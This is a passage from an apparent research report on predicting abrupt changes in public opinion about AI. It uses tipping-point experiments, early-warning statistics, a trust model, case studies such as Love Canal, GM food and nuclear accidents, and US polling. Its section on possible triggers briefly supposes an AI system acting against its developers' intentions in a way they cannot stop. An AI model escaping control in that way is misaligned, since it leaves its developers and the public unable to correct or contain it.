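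Centola's confederates were told to push for change. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2020), Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler studied when people would start a change themselves. They divided 1,020 students in San Diego into 54 societies, most with 20 members. In each period the students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. Blue paid everyone more at first, and every society settled on it. From then on, each student's payoffs had some chance in every period of changing to favour green, until green would have been better for everyone. But partners who chose different colours each paid a penalty, which rose with the number of people in the society choosing the other colour, so the first person to switch paid the most.

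The experimenters derived each student's threshold from these payoffs:

threshold = 0.5 − 0.5(1 + *e*)*b*/*p*.

Here *b* is the benefit of choosing one's preferred colour, *p* is the maximum penalty, and *e* is how many rounds sooner a student thinks the change would come if they switched. The society's tipping point is the threshold of someone who thinks their switch makes no difference (*e* = 0), because once that many people have switched, even this person has a reason to follow.

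A student will go first only if their own threshold is zero or below. If *b*/*p* is 0.14, the tipping point is 43 per cent, and a student will go first only if their *e* is more than six rounds. Andreoni and colleagues estimated that *e* averaged 1.73 with a standard deviation of 1.91, so only about one student in a hundred was that optimistic. If *b*/*p* is 0.4, the tipping point is 30 per cent, *e* has to be only 1.5, and more than half of the students would go first. The model therefore predicts that societies will change if their tipping points are below about 35 per cent, but not if they are higher.

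| What the experimenters varied | Tipping point | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Higher benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| A poll of preferences in period 14 | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about what most people prefer | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Societies of ten people | 43% | 3 of 6 |
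| Reward for the earliest adopters of the winning colour | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster news of others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model was right about 23 of the 24 societies in the first four rows. This is the 96 per cent reported in the abstract of the 2021 published version, *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*. Half of those societies changed, so someone who always made the same guess would have been right 12 times. The experimenters estimated the average and spread of *e* partly from the same societies, but the model also did well when they fitted it to half of the conditions and tested it on the rest. It correctly classified all of Centola's groups too.

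The outcomes in the other five rows were harder to predict. All 30 societies had a tipping point of 43 per cent, and 16 of them changed. A forecaster who knew only the benefits and penalties, and applied the 35 per cent rule to all 54 societies, would have predicted 37 correctly, or 69 per cent. Most of these five conditions worked by changing what people expected of each other. The poll is the clearest example, since it altered nobody's payoff but raised the number of societies that changed from none to five out of six. An opinion poll can therefore help cause the shift it is supposed to measure. Faster news did not have the same effect, apparently because it quickly showed would-be instigators that most people were still choosing blue.

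Both experiments provide good evidence that tipping points exist and that a threshold model can locate them if the forecaster has the right information. Centola's team knew how many people were committed to change because it had placed them there. A pollster knows only how many people say they feel strongly, many of whom would give up after a few awkward conversations. Andreoni's team set the penalty for standing out in dollars and told the students how fast preferences were changing, so they could not all want green while believing that others did not. In a national population, nobody has set the penalty, and people may be quite wrong about what others want.

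The participants also had a direct reason to match their partners, whereas someone who supports stricter AI rules loses nothing when a stranger disagrees. Public positions in a workplace or a legislature, where people lose something by disagreeing with colleagues, resemble the experiments much more than answers to a confidential survey do.

### Early-warning signals

Another approach tries to avoid measuring thresholds at all. An early-warning signal is a statistical change that may precede a tipping point, and researchers look for it in the behaviour of the whole group over time. The reasoning starts with a group at a stable equilibrium that small random events keep disturbing. If a share *λ* of each disturbance remains one step later, the distance from equilibrium, *x*, follows

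*x*ₜ₊₁ = *λx*ₜ + random shock.

When *λ* is small, the group recovers quickly. As it approaches a tipping point of the kind in Granovetter's model, the forces that restore the equilibrium weaken, *λ* rises towards 1, and each shock takes longer to fade. Ecologists call this critical slowing down. Because more of each shock carries over, successive readings become more alike, and their correlation, the lag-1 autocorrelation, equals *λ*. The readings also spread more widely, because new shocks add to what remains of old ones. Their variance is the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − *λ*².

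Granovetter's riot is an example if people can leave as well as join. In his crowd of 100 with an average threshold of 25, *λ* is the slope of the threshold curve at the lower equilibrium. The table shows what happens as the spread of thresholds grows towards the value at which the whole crowd joins.

| Standard deviation of thresholds | Rioters at equilibrium | *λ* | Steps until a tenth of a disturbance remains | Variance relative to the shocks |
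|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 11 | 1.7 | 0.39 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 0.72 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 12.2 | 5.5 | 0.91 | 25 | 5.8 |

The number of rioters hardly changes, while recovery becomes more than fifteen times slower. In principle, an observer could anticipate the jump from this slowdown without knowing anyone's threshold, but most of the warning comes very late.

Warning signals have mainly been tested in lakes. Krueger and colleagues summarise the results in their 2026 review of tipping points across disciplines, a preprint that has not yet passed peer review. In one experiment, ecologists altered the food web of a whole lake, and the signals appeared more than a year before the lake completed its shift. In another, they stopped adding nutrients once the indicators crossed preset limits, and a developing algal bloom reversed. Results were more mixed for five well-documented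 shifts in natural lakes, where indicators often gave a warning, sometimes years ahead, but agreed poorly with each other.

In *Critical dynamics in population vaccinating behavior*, Pananos and colleagues (2017) applied the method to people, using Twitter posts and Google searches about measles from California and the whole United States before and after the measles outbreak that began at Disneyland in late 2014. Signs of slowing recovery appeared a few years before the outbreak. Recovery became faster again afterwards, as people reacted to the outbreak. A mathematical model that combined the spread of measles with opinion about the vaccine produced the same pattern.

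The test is suggestive, but that model's tipping point was widespread vaccine refusal, which never happened. The data fit a population that approached a tipping point and then moved away, but they also fit one that talked about measles differently for other reasons, since the way people used Twitter was also changing in those years.

Boettiger and Hastings (2012) object more generally, in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, that researchers usually test the signals on records of systems known to have collapsed. A system can collapse by chance, after an unlucky run of disturbances, without having become less stable. Just before it does, it will have drifted far from its equilibrium and stayed away for a while, and on a graph this looks like rising variance and autocorrelation. Boettiger and Hastings simulated such systems, selected the runs that happened to collapse, and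 found that the usual indicators gave false alarms too often. The prosecutor's fallacy is the same mistake in court, where a lawyer confuses the chance of seeing the evidence if the defendant is innocent with the chance that the defendant is innocent given the evidence.

Repeatable experiments avoid the problem because they include the cases where nothing happened. Andreoni and colleagues suggest using their laboratory societies for such tests. Krueger and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin look for early warnings in an online game.

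Some tipping happens without warning signs, even in theory. Krueger and colleagues distinguish tipping caused by slow erosion of the equilibrium from tipping caused by random fluctuations or by conditions that change too fast for the system to keep up. Only slow erosion produces the sequence in the table. The crowd with a standard deviation of 12 tips if five more rioters happen to join it, and the earlier data could not have shown that they would.

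Their review also cautions against assuming that the properties of physical tipping points all carry over to societies together. Abruptness, irreversibility and predictability often occur separately. Water freezes abruptly and thaws again, while iron becomes magnetic gradually as it cools past a critical temperature. The general mechanism, in which parts with different thresholds influence each other, carries over best. Clear thresholds and reliable warnings carry over less well, partly because observers often measure societies too rarely to detect them.

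Sampling error makes a rise in autocorrelation hard to detect in opinion polls. Suppose news moves true opinion by about half a point a month, and *λ* rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A monthly poll of 1,000 people adds about 1.6 points of sampling error to every reading. Because that error is unrelated from one month to the next, the autocorrelation in the published figures rises only from about 0.06 to 0.31. With two years of polls before the change and two years after it, the margin of error on that 0.25 rise is more than 0.5. The Reuters/Ipsos question on AI's effect on society began only in March 2026. Search queries and social media posts are far more numerous, but they measure attention better than they measure opinion.

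### Measuring thresholds for AI

The same person may have different thresholds for signing a petition, joining a march and voting for a candidate because of AI, so a researcher has to choose an act before measuring its threshold. Telling a pollster in confidence that one worries about AI hardly has a threshold, since nobody else finds out. We therefore can't learn much from polls in which most American voters say that AI could get out of control about how many of them would do anything about it.

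A survey based on the formula from Andreoni and colleagues would have to ask how much people would gain from the change, how much standing out would hurt them, and whether they think their own action would make a difference. Asking people directly how many others would have to join before they did is simpler, but people are poor judges of how much others influence them. Granovetter's alternative was to infer thresholds from the order in which people joined something similar, but this gave mixed results in the Korean villages.

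Tipping points have been studied outside the laboratory in American neighbourhoods, where many white residents left in the decades after 1940 once the share of black residents passed a certain level. The term "tipping point" comes from this pattern. Krueger and colleagues report that early studies found no universal or predictable level. Later studies did find tipping points, but they differed between cities and were related to white residents' racial attitudes, which were changing. Between 1970 and 2010, the link with attitudes weakened and the availability of housing elsewhere mattered more. Even with decades of data on where people lived, researchers could not find a threshold that applied across cities and periods, and for AI there is no comparable record of past tipping to work from.

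People's beliefs about what others think are easier to measure. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 Americans what share of the country supported major climate policies, such as a carbon tax. Actual support was between 66 and 80 per cent, but the average guesses were between 37 and 43 per cent. People often guess too close to 50 per cent when estimating a large share of anything, but that can't fully explain these results, because the average guesses were below 50 per cent.

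People underestimated support for climate policy even though pollsters had been publishing figures on it for years, so publishing evidence of a majority does not make people aware of it. If the tracking that Dreksler and colleagues recommend found an equally large gap between actual and perceived opinion on AI, perceived norms could change rapidly and by a large amount, and the laboratory societies that changed after a poll suggest that behaviour could follow. If people already know that most others are worried, news of that majority would change little.

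A gap of this kind can arise without preference falsification. Kuran's theory requires people to hide their views to avoid being punished for expressing them, and there is little sign of this among the general public on AI. A majority readily admits to being worried, and people seldom risk their jobs by criticising AI companies in conversation. Concealment is more plausible among people who work for those companies, and possibly among lawmakers.

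Pollsters can use a list experiment to test whether people are hiding their views about AI. They show half of a sample four statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, and ask only how many each person agrees with. Nobody reveals their answer to the sensitive item, but the difference between the two averages estimates the share who agree with it. If that estimate were well above the share who agree when asked directly, people would be hiding their views. With 1,000 people in each half and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about 9 points, so the method would detect only large-scale concealment.

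People who are not afraid to give their views on AI may still be silent because the subject rarely comes up. To an outsider this silence looks the same as preference falsification, and it can leave people just as ignorant of what their neighbours think. But it is easier to end, because people need only a reason to discuss AI, whereas Kuran's silent opponents must first come to believe that speaking has become safe.

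### A model of trust and controversy

In *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, Lai, Liang and Huang (2026) approach predictability by asking whether public trust recovers after a controversy. They study trust in AI systems that governments use for decisions in areas such as welfare and criminal justice, which is a narrower subject than opinion about frontier AI. Their model has one equation for trust, *T*, and another for how intense people perceive the controversy over AI to be, *S*. *T* and *S* are lists with one entry per person.

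The equation for trust is

*T*ₜ₊₁ = *AWT*ₜ + (*I* − *A*)*T*₁ + *BS*ₜ.

The first term is the influence of other people, where *W* records who listens to whom and *A* how easily each person is swayed. The second is people's tendency to return towards the trust they started with (*I* is the identity matrix). In the third, *B* is how strongly each person reacts to controversy, and it is negative because controversy reduces trust.

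The equation for controversy is

*S*ₜ₊₁ = *μ* + Σ *γ*<sup>*t*−*i*</sup>(*αT*ᵢ + *βS*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over all past steps *i* up to *t*. Controversies arise at a background rate *μ*, and past ones generate new ones with strength *β*. The memory of each step fades by a factor *γ*, which lies between 0 and 1. The term with *α* is odd at first sight, because it means that higher trust leads to more controversy. Lai and colleagues justify it on the grounds that people pay more attention to the failures of a system they rely on, but they describe it as a modelling choice without firm evidence behind it.

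Whether trust recovers depends on a matrix *J* that combines the two equations:

*J* = [ *AW*, *B* ; *αI*, (*γ* + *β*)*I* ],

with the semicolon separating its upper and lower rows. The spectral radius *ρ*(*J*), the size of its largest eigenvalue, is the factor by which the most persistent disturbance eventually shrinks or grows at each step. The criterion for stability is *ρ*(*J*) < 1, and *ρ* plays the same part here as *λ* does for early-warning signals. In the basic simulation, *γ* is 0.5, *β* is 0.4 and *ρ* is about 0.90, so a disturbance takes about 22 steps to fall to a tenth of its size. If *β* rises to about 0.5, disturbances stop fading. In these simulations trust and controversy affect each other only weakly, and the boundary lies close to *γ* + *β* = 1. What matters is then how long people remember controversies and how readily one leads to another. The level of trust does not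 enter the criterion at all, so a trusted system can be fragile and a distrusted one stable.

A single scandal, however large, cannot move the model from the stable side to the unstable side, because it changes *T* and *S* but not *J*. Only a change in the parameters can do that, such as the media beginning to connect each new controversy with earlier ones. Lai and colleagues state this and illustrate it by adding a burst of controversy to three simulated networks of ten people, all of which return towards equilibrium.

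This is a result about a model, not a finding about the public. The equations are linear, so a stable system has only one equilibrium, and a shock cannot push it into another. Granovetter's crowd has two equilibria, so a chance event can tip it from one to the other. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out tipping and hysteresis, which real trust probably shows, and that they have not calibrated any parameter to data. Near the stability boundary, the simulated trust levels also leave the range in which the model is meaningful. The model therefore cannot give a probability or a date for a collapse of trust in AI.

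In the model, recovery time near the boundary grows roughly as 1/(1 − *ρ*), so a disturbance lasts about twice as long at *ρ* = 0.95 as at 0.90. If trust took longer to return after each successive controversy of similar size, the system would be losing stability. To check for this, pollsters would have to ask the same trust question before, during and for months after several controversies.

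## Events that trigger sudden changes in opinion

Accidents, scandals and disasters are in the news every day, but hardly any move a national poll by 10 points. Smith could attribute only 14 of the large, fast changes in the General Social Survey mainly to events. To use events in a forecast, forecasters need to know how the few that shift opinion differ from the rest. Some of the best-documented cases involve toxic waste, genetically modified food and nuclear power.

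### From an event to a shift

A focusing event is a sudden, visible and harmful event that draws public and political attention to a problem. The idea comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. Birkland (2018) argues that Kingdon's description was too broad and limits the term to sudden, unpredictable events that push everything else off the agenda. By this definition, a slow rise in unemployment is not a focusing event, however much harm it does.

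People have to notice an event before it can change their opinions, and they notice deaths that happen together much more readily than deaths spread over a year. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, note that poor diet and lack of exercise killed about 300,000 Americans a year but received almost no attention as national problems while the country was worrying about a single waste dump. People also need someone to blame, because they have nothing to demand when a misfortune is nobody's fault.

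Repetition in the media then makes the danger seem more likely, because people tend to judge how probable something is by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic). Kuran and Sunstein (an economist and a legal scholar) argue that this habit can reinforce itself, in a process they call an availability cascade. When someone voices alarm, others find the danger more plausible and repeat the warning, which makes examples even easier to recall.

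Some people join such a cascade because they know little about the risk and sensibly take other people's concern as evidence. Others have doubts but keep quiet, which is called preference falsification, because questioning a danger to children, for example, would make them look callous. A cascade caused only by preference falsification would not show up in a confidential poll.

Kuran and Sunstein count a reaction as a cascade only if some people's alarm frightens others. Millions of people who see the same plane crash and independently decide that flying is dangerous don't meet this definition. They are more like the pedestrians in Weber's example, who open their umbrellas at the same time because it has started to rain.

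Organised groups often determine how far the alarm spreads. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated their policy field. Some groups then tried to widen the issue and others to contain it. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people on any side of politics who deliberately try to start cascades. Their examples include environmental organisations that publicise apparent disasters and companies that publicise enormous damages awards to win support for limiting lawsuits. Afterwards, either attention moves on or lawmakers respond with laws that can outlast the alarm.

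The size of a danger may have little effect on whether opinion shifts suddenly. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports an experiment on arsenic in drinking water. When the resulting cancer was described vividly, people offered about the same amount to remove the risk even when it was ten times as large.

### Love Canal

Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. It covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for one dollar. A school, a playground and more than 200 houses were later built in the area. In 1976, after several unusually wet years, the canal overflowed. That year, monitors found the insecticide Mirex in fish from Lake Ontario, and state officials identified Love Canal as a major source of the chemical.

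Kuran and Sunstein describe what happened next as a cascade. Local newspapers reported children with burns, foul smells and black sludge. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed the findings in early 1978 but judged that the carcinogens posed no threat. In June, a resident named Lois Gibbs read the newspaper reports and began going door to door with a petition. She became president of the homeowners' association and later appeared on national television.

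In early August 1978, New York's health commissioner, Robert Whalen, declared an emergency at Love Canal and asked pregnant women and children under two to leave temporarily. The remaining residents wanted to know why it was safe for older children to stay. Within days, President Carter declared a federal emergency. Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families at the state's expense.

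Scientists who re-examined the evidence soon signalled that the danger had been exaggerated, and some officials toned down their statements, but the alarm continued. In early 1979, Congress heard about studies showing very high rates of miscarriage and disease. The following January, the Justice Department commissioned a study that reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, and someone leaked it before other scientists had reviewed it. Later reviewers rejected the findings from both years. A panel of experts appointed by Carey endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but this had no noticeable influence on what followed. In May 1980, residents held two EPA officials hostage, and within days Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year, Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste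 sites.

Whether the alarm was justified is still disputed. Kuran and Sunstein say nobody has proved that the site posed a significant risk to anyone. They cite follow-up studies that found no abnormal health trends and a 1982 EPA study of 6,000 samples that found no evidence of contamination. But they rely heavily on a book by Aaron Wildavsky, a prominent critic of environmental alarms, and take their summary of the health studies from a report on "unfounded health scares". In 1983, the congressional Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the available data could not show whether the evacuated area was safe. In 2011, state health researchers who had followed former residents reported that premature births had been about 40 per cent more common than expected among children born there before the evacuation. The chromosome study was rightly rejected, but the conclusion that there were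 "no abnormal health trends" was too strong.

Forecasters do not have to settle this dispute, because the reaction was over before anyone had reliable evidence. The scare over Alar, a chemical American growers sprayed on apples, followed the same order. In 1989, an environmental group estimated that Alar would cause cancer in one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The EPA put the figure at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000, but demand for apples had collapsed before the agency's first correction appeared. The manufacturer withdrew Alar from the American market that year. Some scientists still defend the original warning.

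Love Canal is weaker evidence of an abrupt shift in attitudes than it appears. Kuran and Sunstein cite polls in which 80 per cent of Americans favoured prompt federal action on waste sites, but they give no figure from before the scare. The EPA had also been drafting a law before the site became national news. There is better evidence for an effect on salience, since Americans still ranked hazardous waste first among environmental problems in 1987.

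### Genetically modified food in Europe

Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, provides a baseline for the European case. In 1996 and 1999 it asked people whether genetically modified (GM) food was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether it should be encouraged. In *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, Gaskell (2000) counted as opponents those who called it risky, useless and unacceptable and did not want it encouraged. Supporters were those who called it useful and acceptable and wanted it encouraged, whether or not they thought it risky. Gaskell excluded everyone else and called the remaining group the "decided public".

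| Opponents of GM food, share of the decided public | 1996 | 1999 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 39% | 53% | +14 |
| Greece | 51% | 81% | +30 |
| Belgium | 28% | 53% | +25 |
| Britain | 33% | 53% | +20 |
| France | 46% | 65% | +19 |
| Germany | 44% | 51% | +7 |
| Netherlands | 22% | 25% | +3 |
| Austria | 69% | 70% | +1 |
| Sweden | 58% | 59% | +1 |

Most of the shift in these figures came from Europeans ceasing to support GM food rather than becoming opponents. As a share of everyone interviewed, supporters fell from 32 to 21 per cent, while opponents rose only from 20 to 24 per cent. Even if nobody had become an opponent, the loss of supporters would have raised the opponents' share of the decided public from 39 to 49 per cent. Many former supporters had become unsure or held mixed views. British polls by MORI, reported in the Taipei Times (2003), fit this reading.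 Opposition in Britain had stayed at around half since 1996, while support had fallen from above 30 per cent.

The speed of the change is also uncertain, because the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010) lists no surveys between 1996 and 1999. Greece's 30-point rise over those three years must include at least one year with a rise of 10 points or more, but the British and French figures could have risen steadily by six or seven points a year.

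Researchers usually name three triggers for the sudden change in opinion about GM crops. In March 1996, the British government announced that mad cow disease had probably spread to people who ate beef. In late 1996, the first shipments of GM seeds arrived from the United States. In February 1997, Scottish scientists presented Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Only the shipments involved GM crops. Cattle caught mad cow disease from feed made of infected animals, and Dolly was a copy of another sheep, so neither was evidence about whether modified maize was safe to eat.

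Health scandals that had nothing to do with GM food could still affect what people thought of it, by changing whom they trusted. Bonny (2003), in *Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?*, describes a French public that had recently learned of HIV-contaminated blood supplies, the dangers of asbestos and mad cow disease. Many people had concluded that companies and governments sometimes ignored health risks to protect economic interests. When companies and governments vouched for GM food, they reassured people less than they would have ten years earlier.

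The evidence that Dolly the cloned sheep shifted opinion is weaker. Gaskell describes how news coverage turned within days from sheep to designer babies and eugenics. If that had made Europeans afraid of genetic technology in general, they should also have turned against its medical uses. But among people with an opinion, opposition to genetically engineered medicines rose only from 9 to 13 per cent and opposition to genetic testing from 7 to 8 per cent, while opposition to GM crops rose from 21 to 34 per cent. The fear was much more about food and farming than about genes, so mad cow disease is the more plausible influence.

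Even so, opinion cannot simply have jumped after a shock. The 1996 survey took place in the autumn, months after the British announcement, so its figures already included any immediate reaction. *Climate change for biotechnology?* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2003) describes a steady decline in British optimism about biotechnology throughout the 1990s. On Eurobarometer's index, which compares optimists with pessimists, Britain scored 47 in 1993, 26 in 1996 and 5 in 1999. The score fell by 21 points both in the three years before the shipments became an issue and in the three years after.

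Campaign groups and shops turned this unease into pressure. Bonny describes petitions, lawsuits, demonstrations and mass mailings by environmental groups, a farmers' union and critics of globalisation. The campaign attracted enough support to rescue Greenpeace's French branch from serious financial trouble, which gave the branch a reason to continue. In Britain, a small supermarket chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace removed GM ingredients from its products. Larger chains followed, and Gaskell says they did so more to protect their competitive position than because they thought the food unsafe. Shoppers in his focus groups took the withdrawals as proof that they had been right to worry. The withdrawals look like a threshold cascade, since each one made it more awkward for the remaining chains to keep using GM ingredients.

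In the United States, where people were eating the same crops, support declined only slightly in the late 1990s. Regulation was already in place there, farmers had planted millions of acres, and there had been no comparable food scandal.

In Europe, the policy lasted longer than some of the changes in opinion. New approvals stopped in 1999. CORDIS's *Sceptical public leads biotech companies to turn their backs on EU* reports that field trials fell by 76 per cent and that 61 per cent of private biotechnology companies had cancelled GM research projects over four years. By 2005, Europeans were about as optimistic about biotechnology in general as they had been in 1991. Support for GM food in Britain recovered from 47 to 63 per cent of the decided public between 1999 and 2002, then fell back to 48 per cent by 2005, while in France it never recovered.

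### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, but nobody died in the accident. On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive fallout across much of Europe. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Fukushima in Japan, and three reactors melted down. CBS News polls asked Americans nearly the same question around the time of each accident, and other pollsters ran surveys closer in time to the Fukushima accident.

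| Accident and question | Before | After | Time between polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island: approve of building more plants (CBS) | 69% (July 1977) | 46% (April 1979) | 21 months |
| Chernobyl: same question (CBS) | 46% (April 1979) | 34% (1986) | 7 years |
| Fukushima: same question (CBS) | 57% (July 2008) | 43% (March 2011) | 32 months |
| Fukushima: favour more use of nuclear power (Pew) | 47% (October 2010) | 39% (March 2011) | 5 months |
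| Fukushima: favour nuclear power (Gallup) | 57% (early March 2011) | 57% (March 2012) | 12 months |

Three Mile Island coincided with the largest fall in support, but some of that 23-point drop may have come before the accident, because Harris polls had recorded a slow decline during the 1970s. The Chernobyl figures are even harder to interpret because they are seven years apart. For Fukushima, Gallup finished a poll days before the earthquake and found the same level of support a year later. The Pew figures suggest a drop of about 8 points in the weeks after the accident, so either support had recovered within the year or the accident had affected Americans' views on building new plants more than their views on nuclear power itself.

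After Chernobyl, opposition to nuclear power rose much more in some countries than in others. Ortwin Renn's 1990 review *Public responses to the Chernobyl accident* reports increases of more than 30 points in Finland, Greece and Yugoslavia, more than 20 in West Germany, Austria and Italy, and between 12 and 18 in Britain, France, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Fallout alone cannot explain this ranking, since Sweden received a great deal of it. But Swedes had argued about nuclear power for years and voted on it in a 1980 referendum, so fewer of them were forming an opinion for the first time.

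After Fukushima, the polling network WIN-Gallup International surveyed people in 47 countries. Support for nuclear power averaged 49 per cent, down from 57 per cent before the accident, and in Japan it fell from 62 to 39 per cent. The earlier figures are people's recollections of their views a few weeks before, and memory is unreliable after a disaster. The fall in Japan is too large to dismiss for that reason, but its exact size is uncertain.

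Chernobyl's effect on opinion did not last everywhere. By 2005, optimists about nuclear energy outnumbered pessimists in Finland and Italy, two of the countries where the accident had raised opposition most. In France, which had the largest nuclear programme in the European Union, pessimists led by about 20 points. But by then Italians had already voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and their last reactors had closed by 1990. In a second referendum in June 2011, three months after Fukushima, 94 per cent of voters rejected a return to nuclear power. The majority would probably have been smaller if the vote had been held a year earlier.

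### Which events move opinion

Where an event happens explains its effect on public opinion better than the number of victims does. Three Mile Island killed nobody, but it coincided with a larger fall in American support for nuclear power than Fukushima, which forced well over 100,000 people from their homes. Americans could imagine the Pennsylvania accident happening at a plant near them, but they could blame Fukushima on a tsunami that most American plants would never face.

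Existing distrust of officials also matters. The GM shipments of 1996 harmed no one and might have gone unnoticed in a country that trusted its food inspectors. In France, they followed a series of scandals in which officials had been wrong or had concealed what they knew. A forecaster who looked only at the event would therefore miss why the same shipment could set off a controversy in one country and not in another.

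People are more willing to give up a suspect product when they value it less. Gaskell found that Europeans tolerated risks from medical biotechnology because they could see the benefit, while GM food offered shoppers nothing they wanted. Apple buyers could easily switch to pears. Organised groups also have to be ready with a demand, as they were at Love Canal and in the European campaigns.

Finally, an event can change public opinion only if some people are still open to persuasion. In Austria and Sweden, most people with an opinion on GM food already opposed it in 1996, and the events of the next three years barely changed the figures. Sweden's more limited reaction to Chernobyl fits the same explanation.

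The Las Vegas shooting of 1 October 2017 met most of these conditions but changed opinion little. A gunman killed 58 people at a concert, in what was then the deadliest mass shooting in modern American history. The attack was sudden, domestic and visible, and gun control groups had their demands ready. A few days later, Gallup found that 60 per cent of Americans wanted stricter gun laws, compared with 55 per cent a year before. With samples of about 1,000, chance alone could produce a rise almost that large. The missing condition was openness to persuasion, since most Americans had settled views on guns and many owned one.

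That seems to support the list, but the next case does not. In February 2018, a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. Gallup's figure was 67 per cent the following month and back to 61 by October. Americans' views on guns had been just as settled four months before the shooting. The victims' age may have made a difference, or the national campaign that surviving students organised within days. Both explanations are easy to give afterwards, but nobody could have used either to predict a 7-point rise.

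A more general weakness of the list is that it comes from a handful of famous cases. Kuran and Sunstein say they chose examples that illustrate their theory well, and Boettiger and Hastings object to much of the research on early-warning signals for the same reason. Birkland's *After Disaster* uses a better design, comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and including policy failures as well as successes. But it studies what governments did, and there seems to be no equally broad study of how events affected public opinion.

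Forecasts based on older cases may also overestimate the effect of events today. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* treats the COVID-19 pandemic as a massive focusing event accompanied by large amounts of information, misinformation and political polarisation. In 1979, most Americans learned about Three Mile Island from the same few television networks. If people now hear different accounts of the same disaster, they may blame different culprits, and their reactions could partly cancel out in a national poll.

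### Suggested triggers for AI

Experts have offered several conjectures about which events might change opinion on AI. Bracy (2026), in *AI risks are here*, reports on a panel in Dublin that discussed possible "shock events", mainly AI-enabled cyberattacks, harm to children and failures of critical infrastructure such as banking. Simon MacDougall, who introduced the discussion, said that the biggest event does not always lead to new regulation, and that timing, public pressure and media reaction also matter.

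Harm to children fits the historical conditions best. Gill Whitehead of Oxford University told the panel that society has very little tolerance for it, and children were central to both Love Canal and Parkland. But Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute said that causes are hard to prove when the harm comes from private conversations with a chatbot, and that it had taken whistleblowers and internal company studies to produce enough evidence for action on social media. A leaked document could therefore do more to change opinion than the harm itself.

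Job losses, which the panel mentioned only in passing, would affect many more people. But they usually build up over months, and companies can blame weak demand or high interest rates. They are more likely to move opinion gradually, unless a large employer lays off thousands of people in one day and says that AI has replaced them.

Some researchers expect the decisive event to be a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. Such an incident would be sudden, and people could easily blame a company. But if the damage stayed inside computer networks, most people would see nothing memorable, and the affected company would have good reason to describe it as an ordinary security failure. Polls taken around the AI incidents of 2026 offer a first chance to check whether such incidents change opinion.

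AI's benefits could weaken all of these triggers. Many people now use AI at work or at home, so they would lose more by giving it up than apple buyers lost by giving up Alar. After a scandal, they might accept some risk for something useful, as Europeans did with medical biotechnology. They might also distinguish the chatbot they use from the frontier systems they fear, as Europeans distinguished biotechnology in medicine from biotechnology in food.

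A shock does not have to increase support for caution. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, Americans were afraid, and their government responded by trying to speed up technological development. Within a year, Congress had passed a law that put large sums into scientific and technical education. An AI incident that Americans blamed on a careless company could cause as much alarm as one they blamed on China, but the two could move opinion on regulation in opposite directions.

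## What polls on AI show, 2022 to 2026

Pollsters have often asked Americans about AI since 2022, but they have seldom repeated a question. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* describes long-run, comparable data on the subject as rare, because most surveys provide only a snapshot. Answers to the repeated questions clearly jumped once, in the months after ChatGPT's release, and possibly again between 2025 and 2026. Both jumps came before the AI break-ins and the warnings from company leaders in the second half of 2026.

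### Questions that pollsters repeated

Pew Research Center has asked American adults every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. According to Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), the share who were more concerned rose from 38 to 52 per cent between 2022 and 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since.

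Gallup regularly asks workers whether they worry that technology will soon make their jobs obsolete. In August 2026, 27 per cent did, seven points more than a year earlier (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). The figure was 13 per cent when Gallup first asked in 2017, according to a summary of the survey by the news agency dpa-AFX, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology*. Gallup also asks workers whether they think technology is likely to eliminate their job within five years. The share who did rose from 15 per cent in 2025 to 18 per cent in February 2026, when Gallup questioned 23,717 workers (LatestLY, 2026, *AI Adoption in American Workplaces Increases Amid Growing Concerns Over Job Displacement*).

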